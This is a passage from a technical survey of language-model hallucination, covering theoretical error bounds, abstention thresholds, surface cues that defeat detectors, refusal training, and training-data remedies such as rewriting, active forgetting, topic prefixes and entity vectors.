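Here V is the number of valid answers to a question and E is the number of wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it classifies as valid and their total probability in the training text. This difference is small if the model is well calibrated.

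Suppose a model has stored the birthdays of 80 out of 100 people and gives all 365 dates the same probability for the other 20. It classifies a date as valid if its probability is above 1/364, so it accepts the 80 stored birthdays and rejects everything else, including the other 20 true birthdays. True statements make up half of the classification test, so rejecting a fifth of them gives a misclassification rate of 10%. Twice that, minus 1/364, is 19.7% (δ is zero here). The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, because its guesses about the 20 people are almost always wrong.

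The two rates are linked because the model gives little probability to the true answers it rejects. The remaining probability must go to other answers, nearly all of which are false.

To estimate how many birthdays a model will lack, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If s is the share of N training statements whose fact appears only once, then with a probability of at least 99%,

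error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The familiar rule that the error rate is at least 20% when 20% of facts appear only once is an approximation for very large collections. For a well-calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% with a million statements about birthdays, and about 19% with a billion.

This second proof assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to anything in the question. That is reasonable for birthdays but not for native languages, which a model can sometimes guess from a surname, so it can do better than the formula allows. The formula also doesn't explain some errors. Models often invent references to publications, even though most publications are mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may represent lists of publications badly.

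### Would a stated penalty work?

Kalai and colleagues argue that a model can always avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, contrary to some researchers' claim that hallucinations are inevitable. The minimum hallucination rate applies to models that match the statistics of their training text, and later training can move a model away from those statistics. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, but it would have little use.

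Another objection, raised in *Innovation* (2026), is that the earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala counts a statement as a fact if it belongs to the range of documents the training text comes from, whether or not it is true. The newer proof treats errors as falsehoods but assumes that the training text contains none. Real training text includes falsehoods, so the actual error rate should be higher than the minimum.

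It is also unclear whether models adjust to a stated confidence threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should have raised it. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt included the probability that their answer was correct.

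The four larger models in Kalai and colleagues' study did decline more often as the threshold rose, so this failure may be specific to smaller models. Moon's results also don't refute the argument about incentives, which concerns how developers would train models if the scoring changed. Such training may not be easy, though. When Moon trained one model at four thresholds, it answered less often as the threshold rose, but its decisions didn't match the training rule closely enough to pass a test fixed in advance.

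Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. The rule also helps only if the model's false answers have low confidence, because even a model that followed it perfectly would give every answer whose confidence exceeded the threshold.

### Why a strong cue gives a confident guess

A guess made without any cue is easy to detect. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three dates were wrong, and the disagreement between them showed that the model was guessing.

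Suppose 90 of 100 people with a certain surname were born in Russia, and a model has stored nothing else about them. If it is well calibrated, it will answer "Russia" with 90% confidence for all 100. It will be wrong about 10 of them, so no confidence threshold can separate the errors from the correct answers. Repeating the question doesn't help either, because the model will usually say "Russia" again.

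Entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, has the same weakness. It is calculated as

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the possible answers. With natural logarithms, ten equally likely countries give an entropy of 2.30. A split of 90% and 10% between two countries gives 0.33, which would normally suggest a reliable answer.

Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, note that entropy fails to flag a wrong answer that a model repeats with high certainty. They recommend also checking calibration by comparing a model's confidence with how often it is right. This can reveal general overconfidence, but it would not reveal a problem in the Russian example, where the model is 90% confident and right 90% of the time.

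Repeated errors are common. With the consistency check described above, GPT-5 still answered 14% of all questions wrongly, which was a quarter of the answers it gave. Strong cues could explain some of these errors, but so could false statements in the training text.

### Invented people with informative surnames

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, varied the strength of a cue to test its effect. They invented 20,000 people, each with a first name, middle name, surname and six attributes, such as a city of birth, a university and an employer. They linked surnames to particular attribute values. Each person received the value linked to their surname with probability ρ, and a random value otherwise. At ρ = 0 the surname carries no information about the attributes, and at ρ = 0.9 it nearly always predicts them.

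They trained small models of the GPT-2 type on 50 descriptions of each of 10,000 people. They then asked about the birthplaces of 2,000 of those people and of new people, whom they created by changing only the middle names. Detectors had to tell answers about real members of the training set from answers about the new people, which all counted as hallucinations. The researchers compared five detectors:

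- perplexity, which is high when the model gives the words of its answer low probabilities
- logit entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words
- window entropy, which does the same within a short stretch of text
- an attention score, calculated from the model's attention heads
- a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors

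The detectors were evaluated by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random correct answer. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Some detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but their scores fell sharply as ρ rose, and most were unreliable at 0.9. The same happened with SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model already pretrained on ordinary text. Another experiment used the wording of the question as the cue instead of the surname. Perplexity's score was almost perfect without the correlation but collapsed as the correlation grew, and most of the other detectors' scores also fell.

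This tests whether a detector can recognize people the model has never seen, which is slightly different from recognizing false answers. The new people have no true birthplace. If they had followed the same rule as everyone else, guessing from the surname would have been right at least 90% of the time at ρ = 0.9. The model's confidence was therefore reasonable for a guess, but it gave users no way to tell that the answer was a guess.

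Wang and colleagues also prove a version of this result for kernel regression, a simpler method that predicts a label from similar examples. In some regions of their artificial data, 99% of cases have the same label, while in another region the labels are random. A model that memorizes its training examples and still generalizes well becomes almost as confident about new cases in the predictable regions as about the examples it memorized. On their scale, memorized examples score 1 and these new cases approach 0.98, so any threshold below that accepts the guesses, though the proof doesn't rule out a threshold between 0.98 and 1. A model that only memorized would have no confidence in new cases, so its guesses would be easy to detect, but it would also have learned no patterns.

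### The same effect in existing models

Wang and colleagues then asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models each SimpleQA question ten times. They couldn't control the cues in these models' training text, so they measured how strongly the question and the model's answer were associated in Wikipedia. To score the association between two names or terms, they divided the number of articles that mention both by the number that mention at least one.

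When this overlap was higher, the models rated their own confidence higher and repeated the same answer more often. This is partly desirable, because true, well-documented facts also produce a high overlap. The results for the two smaller models are better evidence, because the researchers tested how well five detectors separated right answers from wrong ones. All five did worse as overlap rose, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the highest overlap.

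When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, the model named the Association for Computing Machinery. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The overlap between "computer scientist" and the wrong society was 0.0785, compared with 0.0099 for the right one. Her name also overlapped more with the wrong society, though both figures for her name were tiny. The model's answer is on topic and false, as the argument about cues predicts, but a single example can't show that the association caused the error.

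### Training models to decline

Refusal training adds examples in which the correct reply is "I don't know". Wang and colleagues wrote such examples about people who had not appeared in training, then tested the models on other unseen people with similar names. As ρ rose, the models said "I don't know" less often and correctly answered fewer questions about people they had seen. Increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters didn't prevent the decline.

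One likely reason is that the two kinds of training example conflict. When ρ is high, a surname almost determines the answer for people the model has seen, but the model must decline to answer for other people with the same surname. To do both, it has to use the full name, even though the surname alone would usually be enough to answer for the people it has seen.

Models that had learned to say "I don't know" about some attributes did not say it about others, even when surnames carried no information. These models were small and trained on a limited set of questions, so commercial models may generalize better.

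### When a name seems familiar

A model could decline more reliably if it had an internal signal for whether it can recall facts about the person or thing in the question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such signals in two Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vector into many components, with only a few of them active at once. They looked for components that distinguish known basketball players, films, songs and cities from unknown ones. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two details about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

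Some components were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four categories. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The clearest signals were in the middle layers.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the signals in the version of Gemma trained for conversation. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made the smallest model decline almost every question, even one about a famous basketball player. Removing that signal from the model's weights made it decline much less often. The model normally declined to answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer when the researchers strengthened the "known" signal. The changes were large, about twice the size of the vector they altered, and the effects were weaker in the two larger models.

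The researchers had found these signals in the model before it was trained for conversation, so refusal training may reuse them. The "unknown" signal also reduced later heads' attention to the name, which would make it harder for them to extract facts about it.

In 2025, Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A tendency to decline was active by default, and signals for familiar names suppressed it.

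A model can recognize a name without having stored the fact in question. For example, it might know two films that Daniel Ceccaldi appeared in but not his native language. The familiar name could then keep the model from declining to answer, while his Italian-looking surname led it to answer "Italian". This would explain how a cue can lead to a false answer in a model that is able to decline, but these experiments did not test the two effects together.

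A model can also have a signal to decline that is too weak to stop it from answering. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each question, they took the score of the most likely first word of an answer and subtracted the score of the most likely first word of a refusal. The difference was usually smaller for unanswerable questions, but it still favoured answering in 27% of them on average. The parts of the model that favoured declining acted in later layers than those that favoured answering, and were often too weak to reverse the result.

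A small classifier trained on the activity of these parts made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models themselves. The questions either had no definite answer or lacked the text needed to answer them, so the results may not apply to an ordinary question about a fact the model failed to store, where the model can guess a plausible answer from a surname.

### Error rates in late 2026

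The newest results come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a closed-book test that Artificial Analysis revised in October 2026. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54. The published figures imply that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. It therefore recalled less than Claude Fable 5.1 but declined far more of the questions it could not answer.

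Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct. This was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and about 69% for Claude Fable 5.1. Because the rate excludes fully correct responses, 69% doesn't mean that most of Claude Fable 5.1's answers were false. The lowest rate among the leading results was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. An earlier edition of the results listed 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Even a model that has stored few facts can reach such a rate by declining to answer almost every question it would get wrong.

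When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above 0. Models have probably improved more since then than their scores show, because the revised version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

These rates count every false answer, whether or not surface cues caused it, so they are an upper limit on how often cues caused errors on this test. For Gemini 4 Carbon, that limit is about 5% of questions.

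## Remedies in the training text and procedure

Refusal training can prevent a false answer without supplying the true one. The same is true of debiased fine-tuning, which weakened GPT-J's preference for frequent answers without improving it on new facts, and of the true/false training that taught BERT to judge negated sentences. To give a model the right answer, developers can change the text it learns from or the way it learns from that text. Such a change could weaken the association that favours "Toronto", or raise the score of "Ottawa" without changing that association.

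### Facts linked by a temporary attribute

A sentence such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" puts the subject, relation and object side by side. A model can learn to predict the last word by associating it with the other words. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) tests whether models learn facts better from text in which this shortcut doesn't work.

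They invented 20 countries, gave each a capital, and gave each capital an animal it is famous for. Copperton, for example, is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lion. They then expressed these facts in two kinds of text:

- Narrative text states each fact directly, in ten different wordings.
- Referencing text links the names only through a temporary attribute. A passage might describe Copperton as green, Brightwater as red, Salton as blue and Clearview as yellow, then add that Andoria's capital is green.

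A reader of the second passage can work out that Copperton is the capital, although all four cities appear equally often with Andoria. Copperton may be blue in another passage, so its colour is not a reliable clue across passages. Some referencing passages were multiple-choice questions that used a letter instead of a colour.

The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of each model on the two kinds of text and calculated two ratios:

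comparison ratio = P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / P(another city | "The capital city of Andoria is")

negation ratio = P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

A model that only associates the words should have a high comparison ratio and a negation ratio near 1 (a logarithm near 0). A model that has stored the fact and understands "not" should score well on both. After training on narrative text, the logarithms for Llama 3 8B were 13.6 for comparison and 0.003 for negation, so "not" made almost no difference to Copperton's probability. After training on referencing text, they were 2.1 for comparison and 3.4 for negation.

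The negation ratio is weak evidence by itself, because even much newer models often repeat a correct answer after "not". Questions that require a model to use the facts are more informative. The table gives the percentage of these questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly.

| Question | Example | Narrative text | Referencing text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100 | 100 |
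| Multiple choice | The same, with four options | 58.2 | 98.8 |
| Reverse | Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Indirect | Whose famous animal is faster, Copperton's or Northbridge's? | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| Two-step | Which animal is Andoria's capital famous for? | 38.8 | 92.5 |

The results for Gemma 7B and Llama 3 70B were similar. After training on narrative text, Llama 3 70B answered only 35.0% of the two-step questions correctly, so using a larger model did not solve the problem.

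The multiple-choice result should be read with caution. Zhang and colleagues point out that this score is meaningless for a model trained on multiple-choice passages. Two of their three referencing templates are such passages, and they don't make clear whether the model that scored 98.8% was trained on them. They also chose the training settings that worked best on multiple choice. The first problem doesn't affect the two-step questions, where the gap is even wider.

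Zhang and colleagues conclude that models learn mostly co-occurrence from narrative text, but learn the facts themselves from referencing text. But referencing text also gives the model practice in using a fact. To predict "green" at the end of the passage, the model has to identify Copperton as the capital and then find Copperton's colour. Two-step questions require much the same procedure, so the model may have learned to use facts this way rather than to store them differently.

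Referencing text also does not remove co-occurrence altogether. Copperton appears in every passage about Andoria's capital, while the other cities vary from passage to passage, so someone who counted words across all the passages would still pick Copperton.

The researchers repeated the comparison with real facts that editors had recently added to Wikipedia. Llama 3 8B answered 27.4% of the multi-step questions correctly before training, 61.3% after training on direct statements and 74.6% after training on referencing text. Before training, it had also answered 81.3% of the single-step questions correctly, so it already knew many of the facts, and part of the improvement probably came from using them better.

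These results do not show that referencing text would help a model resist an existing cue. Toronto appears with Canada more often than Ottawa does, but no city competes with Andoria's capital in this way. The comparison ratio also gives some reason to doubt that referencing text would help. If the published logarithms are natural ones, they correspond to differences in score, and Copperton led a random city by only 2.1 points after referencing text. In the worked example about Canada, Toronto's association with the country gave it an advantage over Ottawa that was almost as large, at 2 points. Referencing text seems to make facts more usable, but its effect on competing associations is unknown.

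### Active forgetting

Turning ordinary text into referencing text requires someone, or another model, to find the facts and rewrite them. Zhang and colleagues therefore also proposed a method that works with direct statements, which they call active forgetting:

1. Fine-tune the whole model on the text until its predictions stop improving.
2. Reset the upper two thirds of the layers to their values from before fine-tuning, and keep the changes in the lower third.
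3. Fine-tune the whole model on the same text again.

The reasoning is that a model learns word associations faster than facts. Once the associations are enough to predict the text, the penalty can't fall further, so nothing pushes the model to learn the facts properly. The reset removes many of the associations and raises the penalty, so the second round of training has errors to correct.

The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, again as percentages of correct answers.

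| Method | Invented facts, multiple choice | Invented facts, two-step | Recent real facts, multi-step | Wikipedia articles, multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 58.2 | 38.8 | 61.3 | 30.9 |
| Fine-tuning only the lower third | 51.2 | 40.5 | 59.6 | 30.1 |
| Active forgetting | 71.3 | 51.2 | 66.2 | 33.0 |

Active forgetting improved every score, but by much less than referencing text did. On the two-step questions about invented facts, it added 12 points, compared with 54 for referencing text.

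Fine-tuning only the lower third of the layers, as a control, mostly made the scores slightly worse. It should have helped if lower layers could store only facts and upper layers only associations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the lower layers learn associations too when no other layers can change. In that case, where facts and associations are stored depends on how the model is trained. Without a further control, such as resetting a different set of layers, it is hard to tell whether the second round helps because the associations are gone or because any large disturbance followed by more training would help.

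The researchers chose the layers based on another experiment, in which they undid the effects of fine-tuning layer by layer. After fine-tuning on narrative text, simple answers depended mainly on changes in the middle layers, while multiple-choice answers depended on changes in the lower third. After fine-tuning on referencing text, both kinds of answer depended on the lower third.

This seems to conflict with Meng and colleagues' view that middle layers store facts. The conflict is partly about naming, since their peak in GPT-2 XL was at layer 15 of 48, just inside the lower third. The two methods also measure different things. Causal tracing finds the internal vectors that carry a fact from the model's original training, whereas undoing fine-tuning finds the parameter changes that a new fact depends on. Choe and colleagues' results for Qwen suggest that neither finding will hold for every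 type of model.

Zhang and colleagues studied only fine-tuning, so they don't know whether either method would work when a model trains from scratch. Their main experiment used 40 invented facts written from templates, and the models could not write out intermediate steps. Each country had only one fact, so a model could name Andoria's capital even if it ignored the word "capital". Heinzerling and Inui avoided this problem by giving each person both a place of birth and a place of death.

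### Why a fact needs several wordings

Repeating the same sentence is not a very effective way to strengthen a fact, although stating the fact more often is the usual approach. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gave attributes such as the person's birth city, university and employer. They trained small models on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

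When the text contained one biography per person, with the attributes always in the same order, the models could recite the biographies but answered almost none of the new questions. Larger models and longer training did not help. Accuracy rose sharply when the text included several versions of each biography, with different wording or sentence order.

Allen-Zhu and Li then examined the models' internal vectors. Models trained without the extra versions spread information about a person across the words of the biography, while models trained with them stored nearly all of it at the person's name.

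A likely reason is that in a fixed biography, the same birthday, city and university always come before the employer. The model can link the employer to that whole sequence, which is missing from a short question. If the order varies, the name is the most reliable guide. Varied text therefore strengthens a fact and also reduces the model's dependence on the surrounding words, which are one kind of surface cue. The answer then depends on the subject, as recall requires.

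When the researchers rewrote only some of the biographies, the models also answered more questions about the people whose biographies were left unchanged. The researchers could also skip rewriting by mixing questions and answers into the training text from the start. A model trained this way on one biography per person answered 86.6% of the questions about people for whom it had seen no questions.

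Also in 2023, Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", which Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, summarize as difficulty learning that B is A from text stating that A is B. A model trained on "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" is trained to predict "Canada" after "Ottawa", but not "Ottawa" after "Canada". Rewriting the sentence as "Canada's capital is Ottawa" trains the model to predict "Ottawa" after "Canada".

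However, word order can't be the whole problem. Zhang and colleagues' narrative text stated facts in both directions, yet Llama 3 8B answered only about half of the reverse questions. The difficulty seems milder in recent models such as GPT-5, which Calderon and colleagues also tested on reverse questions.

### Having a model write the study material

Few facts have hundreds of natural restatements, so researchers now use language models to write more. Yang and colleagues started with 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. Their program, EntiGraph, prompts GPT-4 Turbo to list the important people, places and concepts in a document, then to write about how two or three of them are related in that document. It repeats the second step for many combinations. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times the original amount.

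Llama 3 8B answered 39.5% of 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the documents correctly before training and 56.2% after training on the new text. Guessing would score 25%. Training on the original documents alone made the model worse. Plain rephrasing did not solve the problem either, and its benefit grew slowly as the amount of rephrased text increased.

It may seem odd that a model learns more from text that adds no new information. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which a document links A to B and B to C, but never A to C. A reader can infer the third link, while a language model that memorizes only stated links can't. EntiGraph writes it down. The share of possible links the model knows after t rounds of writing is approximately

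p + C × [1 − Σ μ(k)(1 − a_k)^t],

where p is the share it learns from the original text and C is the further share that it can gain from inference. The missing links fall into groups. Group k makes up a fraction μ(k) of them, and each round adds any particular link in that group with probability a_k. Progress is fast while easy links remain, then slows and stops. A curve of this form closely fitted the measured accuracy. It also implies a limit, because rewriting can't teach a fact that the source neither states nor implies.

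*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) tests a method in which a model suggests study strategies for each document, such as arranging events on a timeline or writing a quiz, and then applies each one to produce new training text. The researchers compared this method with simpler ones on 3,449 difficult questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, using Llama 3.1 8B and about 4 billion words of generated text per method.

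| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No further training | 7.4% |
| Original articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active reading, general strategies | 63.3% |
| Active reading, strategies chosen for the type of test | 66.3% |

The same model scored 65.9% without further training when the relevant article was in its prompt, so active reading worked about as well as providing the article.

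In a sample of 100 questions, generated questions and answers contained the required facts slightly more often than active reading did, but led to lower scores, so more complete coverage doesn't explain active reading's advantage. Lin and colleagues think the advantage comes from its more varied text. That would fit Allen-Zhu and Li's results, although Lin and colleagues did not test variety separately.

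### Rewriting at the scale of pretraining

The articles in that experiment made up only about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues added other articles to the training text, scores on the original questions fell sharply, even with less than 2% of Wikipedia. A higher learning rate and a larger share of ordinary text reversed the decline.

The weaker intermediate models gave answers that were related to the question but wrong. Asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, one of them named Geoffrey Hinton, who won it in a different year. The model had apparently learned to associate Hinton with the award without learning which year he won it. Rewritten text can therefore teach an association before it teaches the fact, which can lead to on-topic false completions.

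The final model trained on 1 trillion tokens of text rewritten from 6 million Wikipedia articles, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. Its score on SimpleQA rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, above the 17.1% of a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. It gained only 2 to 4 points on two tests with more familiar facts.

Developers of larger models also rewrite text. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), the technical report on a model with 1 trillion parameters, compares three ways of presenting Wikipedia text to an early version of the model. The model scored 23.8% on SimpleQA after ten passes through the original text, 27.4% after ten passes through one rephrased version, and 28.9% after one pass through ten different versions. All three methods presented the material ten times, so variety probably accounts for the difference between the last two scores. The improvement is much smaller than the one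 Lin and colleagues obtained with a narrow set of articles.

Rewriting whole passages leaves the selection of facts to the model, which tends to omit minor names, exact dates and rows of tables. In *AFCS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead extracted 312.7 million individual facts from Wikipedia, checked them against the source, and had a model write about selected facts in several formats. In a sample, the generated text included 85% of the source facts, compared with 73% for WRAP and 77% for Nemotron-CC, which both rewrite passages.

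They then continued training OLMo-3-7B on 20 billion tokens from each method. The table gives the percentage of PopQA questions the model answered correctly, grouped by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page.

| Monthly page views | Before | WRAP | Nemotron-CC | AFCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 25.1 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 38.2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 11.6 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 20.6 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 26.1 |
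| Over 10,000 | 50.6 | 48.7 | 51.1 | 49.9 |

AFCS helped most with less popular subjects and did nothing for the most popular ones. Both the number of facts and the variety of text mattered. With the same amount of training, the overall PopQA score was 29.8% for the full mixture of formats, 27.0% for questions and answers alone, and 24.8% for questions and answers that covered only half of the facts.

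The method also worked as a small part of a larger training run. When AFCS text replaced 5 billion of 100 billion tokens in a later stage of OLMo-3's training, the PopQA score rose from 23.2% to 26.1%. The average on 12 general tests rose by about one point, although five of the 12 scores fell.

Even so, the model probably learned many of the facts only weakly. On a revised version of SimpleQA, the AFCS model answered 6.2% of the questions correctly when it gave one answer, but at least one of 64 sampled answers was correct for 37.5% of the questions. Some of those correct answers must have been lucky guesses, but others may have been stored facts that usually ranked below a more strongly associated word. Wang and colleagues caution that a fact's presence in the training text doesn't guarantee that the model stores or retrieves it.

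Rewriting can also introduce errors. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), a study of Portuguese models, reports that rewriting good source text improved the average score but could slightly lower scores on general knowledge, possibly because it distorted some facts. This risk grows with the amount of generated text, and *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a collection of 486 billion tokens made by rephrasing web pages.

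These results are good evidence that rewriting adds usable facts, but they do not show that it weakens surface cues, because the researchers did not test the models with misleading names, misprimes or negation. A rewritten article repeats the fact, but it usually also puts the subject and the answer together more often, so a higher score could come from the fact or from the added co-occurrence. The AFCS table shows large gains for obscure subjects and none for famous ones, which is what added facts would produce.

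Adding facts may still be enough in many cases, as in the worked example, where the stored fact outweighed Toronto's association with Canada. The effect on overshadowing is less certain, because ten new versions of every article would leave the ratio of common to rare facts unchanged. AFCS might reduce overshadowing because it keeps at most two questions and answers per fact, but Wang and colleagues did not examine this.

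### Topic prefixes and the ends of sentences

Training can also change which parts of a text a model learns from. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) looked at errors in longer passages written by models with up to 530 billion parameters. One common error was to replace a name with a similar one. The largest model attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman, whose books are similar to those of the actual author, Nicholas Sparks.

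Lee and colleagues traced such errors partly to the way developers cut documents into pieces for training. A sentence such as "He previously served as a U.S. senator" is of little use if the piece doesn't include the person's name. Their remedy, the topic prefix, puts a Wikipedia article's title before each of its sentences. This resembles one of Allen-Zhu and Li's ways of varying a biography, which replaces each pronoun with the person's full name.

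Another remedy, the sentence-completion loss, ignores prediction errors in the first half of each sentence so that training concentrates on the second half. The word that determines whether a sentence is true usually comes late. For example, a sentence about someone's father can't be false until it states something about him.

The effect was measured by giving the models the start of a text and comparing the continuation with Wikipedia. The named-entity error is the share of names, dates and similar items in the continuation that do not appear in the relevant article. The entailment ratio is the share of continuations that a separate model judges to follow from Wikipedia sentences. The table shows both measures for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, with ordinary sampling and with factual-nucleus sampling.

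| Training | Named-entity error, ordinary sampling | Named-entity error, factual-nucleus | Entailment ratio, ordinary sampling | Entailment ratio, factual-nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.4% | 42.1% | 2.9% | 10.1% |
| More training on Wikipedia | 52.5% | 42.7% | 2.8% | 7.1% |
| Wikipedia with topic prefixes | 34.4% | 27.6% | 4.2% | 8.7% |
| Topic prefixes and sentence-completion loss | 31.6% | 23.6% | 7.6% | 17.4% |

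More training on Wikipedia alone had almost no effect on the named-entity error, so reliable text was not enough. Topic prefixes lowered the error by 18 points with ordinary sampling. But the measure counts any name that appears in the article as correct, even if the sentence uses it wrongly. An article about Canada mentions Toronto, so "The capital of Canada is Toronto" would not count as an error. A model can improve its score by staying closer to the topic, without becoming more accurate.

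The entailment ratio is stricter, and by this measure topic prefixes helped little. With factual-nucleus sampling, they lowered the ratio from 10.1% to 8.7%. The prefixes seem mainly to strengthen the association between a subject and the words in its article, more than they add facts. Adding the sentence-completion loss then doubled the ratio to 17.4%, which is better evidence that the model learned what the sentences state. Lee and colleagues did not test whether either change made the models less sensitive to cues.

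### Less randomness late in a sentence

In ordinary nucleus sampling, the software ranks the possible next words, keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold p, and chooses randomly among them. Factual-nucleus sampling lowers this threshold as a sentence goes on, because a random choice near the end is more likely to make the sentence false. For the token at position t, the threshold is

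p_t = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1)).

The threshold returns to p at the start of each new sentence. In the table above, p and λ are both 0.9 and the minimum ω is 0.3, so the threshold reaches its minimum at the twelfth token.

Combined with both training changes, this method reduced the largest model's named-entity error from 33.3% to 14.5% and raised its entailment ratio from 11.8% to 25.5%, but the text also became much less varied. The original model had a higher entailment ratio, 31.9%, when it always chose the most probable word, but its text was then even less varied and often repetitive.

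In the worked example, the sampling method helps only if the model has stored the fact. If the model writes "The capital of Canada is" itself, the city is the sixth token and the threshold has fallen to 0.53. With the stored fact, Ottawa's 88% exceeds that threshold on its own, so the software excludes Toronto, which it would still consider under a constant threshold of 0.9. Without the stored fact, Toronto's 84% excludes Ottawa in the same way, so the model makes the error more consistently, as it does at a low temperature.

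## Remedies that add entity vectors, retrieval or separate memory

Isaac Newton was born in 1642, by the calendar then in use in England. The false sentence "Isaac Newton was born in 1641" differs by a single digit, and almost everything a model learns about grammar, biography or the seventeenth century fits both sentences. A transformer has to store the detail that separates them in the same parameters that handle everything else. It also tends to give neighbouring years similar vectors, because they appear in similar sentences. A database holds one value for Newton's birth year, so it is no more likely to return 1641 than 1941.

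Some researchers therefore want to build a lookup table into the model. In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) argue that ordinary layers can in principle learn simple associations, such as birthdays and capital cities, but that a table would do so with less compute. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) add that a transformer uses several layers to identify the person a name refers to. In an example they take from earlier research, a model that read "Diana, Princess of Wales" represented "Wales" as a country in its first three layers, as a title in the fourth, and as Diana herself only in the sixth.

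This argument is about efficiency and doesn't show that transformers can't store facts. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models had stored nearly all the facts in their test but often failed to recall them. Extra storage would not solve that problem by itself, because a lookup helps only if the model searches with a key that leads to the right entry. A key that captures both the subject and the relation would give something close to recall, but with a key that captures only what a name looks like, the lookup would rely on the same surface cue the model did.

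### Replacing a name with a vector

Poerner and colleagues compared E-BERT with BERT on LAMA-UHN, the version of LAMA without helpful names. E-BERT takes its vectors for people and things from Wikipedia2Vec, a program that places words and Wikipedia articles in the same vector space. Wikipedia2Vec learns the vectors by predicting words from neighbouring words, articles from the articles they link to, and words from the article they belong to.

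BERT can't use these vectors directly, because the numbers in its own word vectors mean something different. Poerner and colleagues therefore looked for a matrix W that converts one kind into the other. They took the words that appear in both vocabularies and chose W to minimize

Σ ‖W × (Wikipedia2Vec vector of the word) − (BERT vector of the word)‖².

The vectors for Wikipedia articles and words share a space, so the same matrix also converts the vector for the article on Jean Marais into one that BERT can process like a word. BERT stays unchanged. Training the Wikipedia vectors took about six hours on 32 ordinary processors.

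E-BERT-concat gives BERT the vector followed by the name, unlike E-BERT-replace, the version in the earlier comparison. ERNIE and KnowBert also combine names with vectors, but they add new layers to BERT and need further training. The table shows the percentage of LAMA questions each model answered correctly, with its lead over BERT in brackets. All the models use the smaller BERT size.

| Model | Original LAMA | After string match filter | LAMA-UHN |
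|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 29.2 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| ERNIE | 30.4 (+1.2) | 25.5 (+3.2) | 24.7 (+4.5) |
| KnowBert | 31.7 (+2.5) | 25.6 (+3.3) | 24.6 (+4.4) |
| E-BERT-concat | 36.2 (+7.0) | 32.6 (+10.3) | 31.1 (+10.9) |

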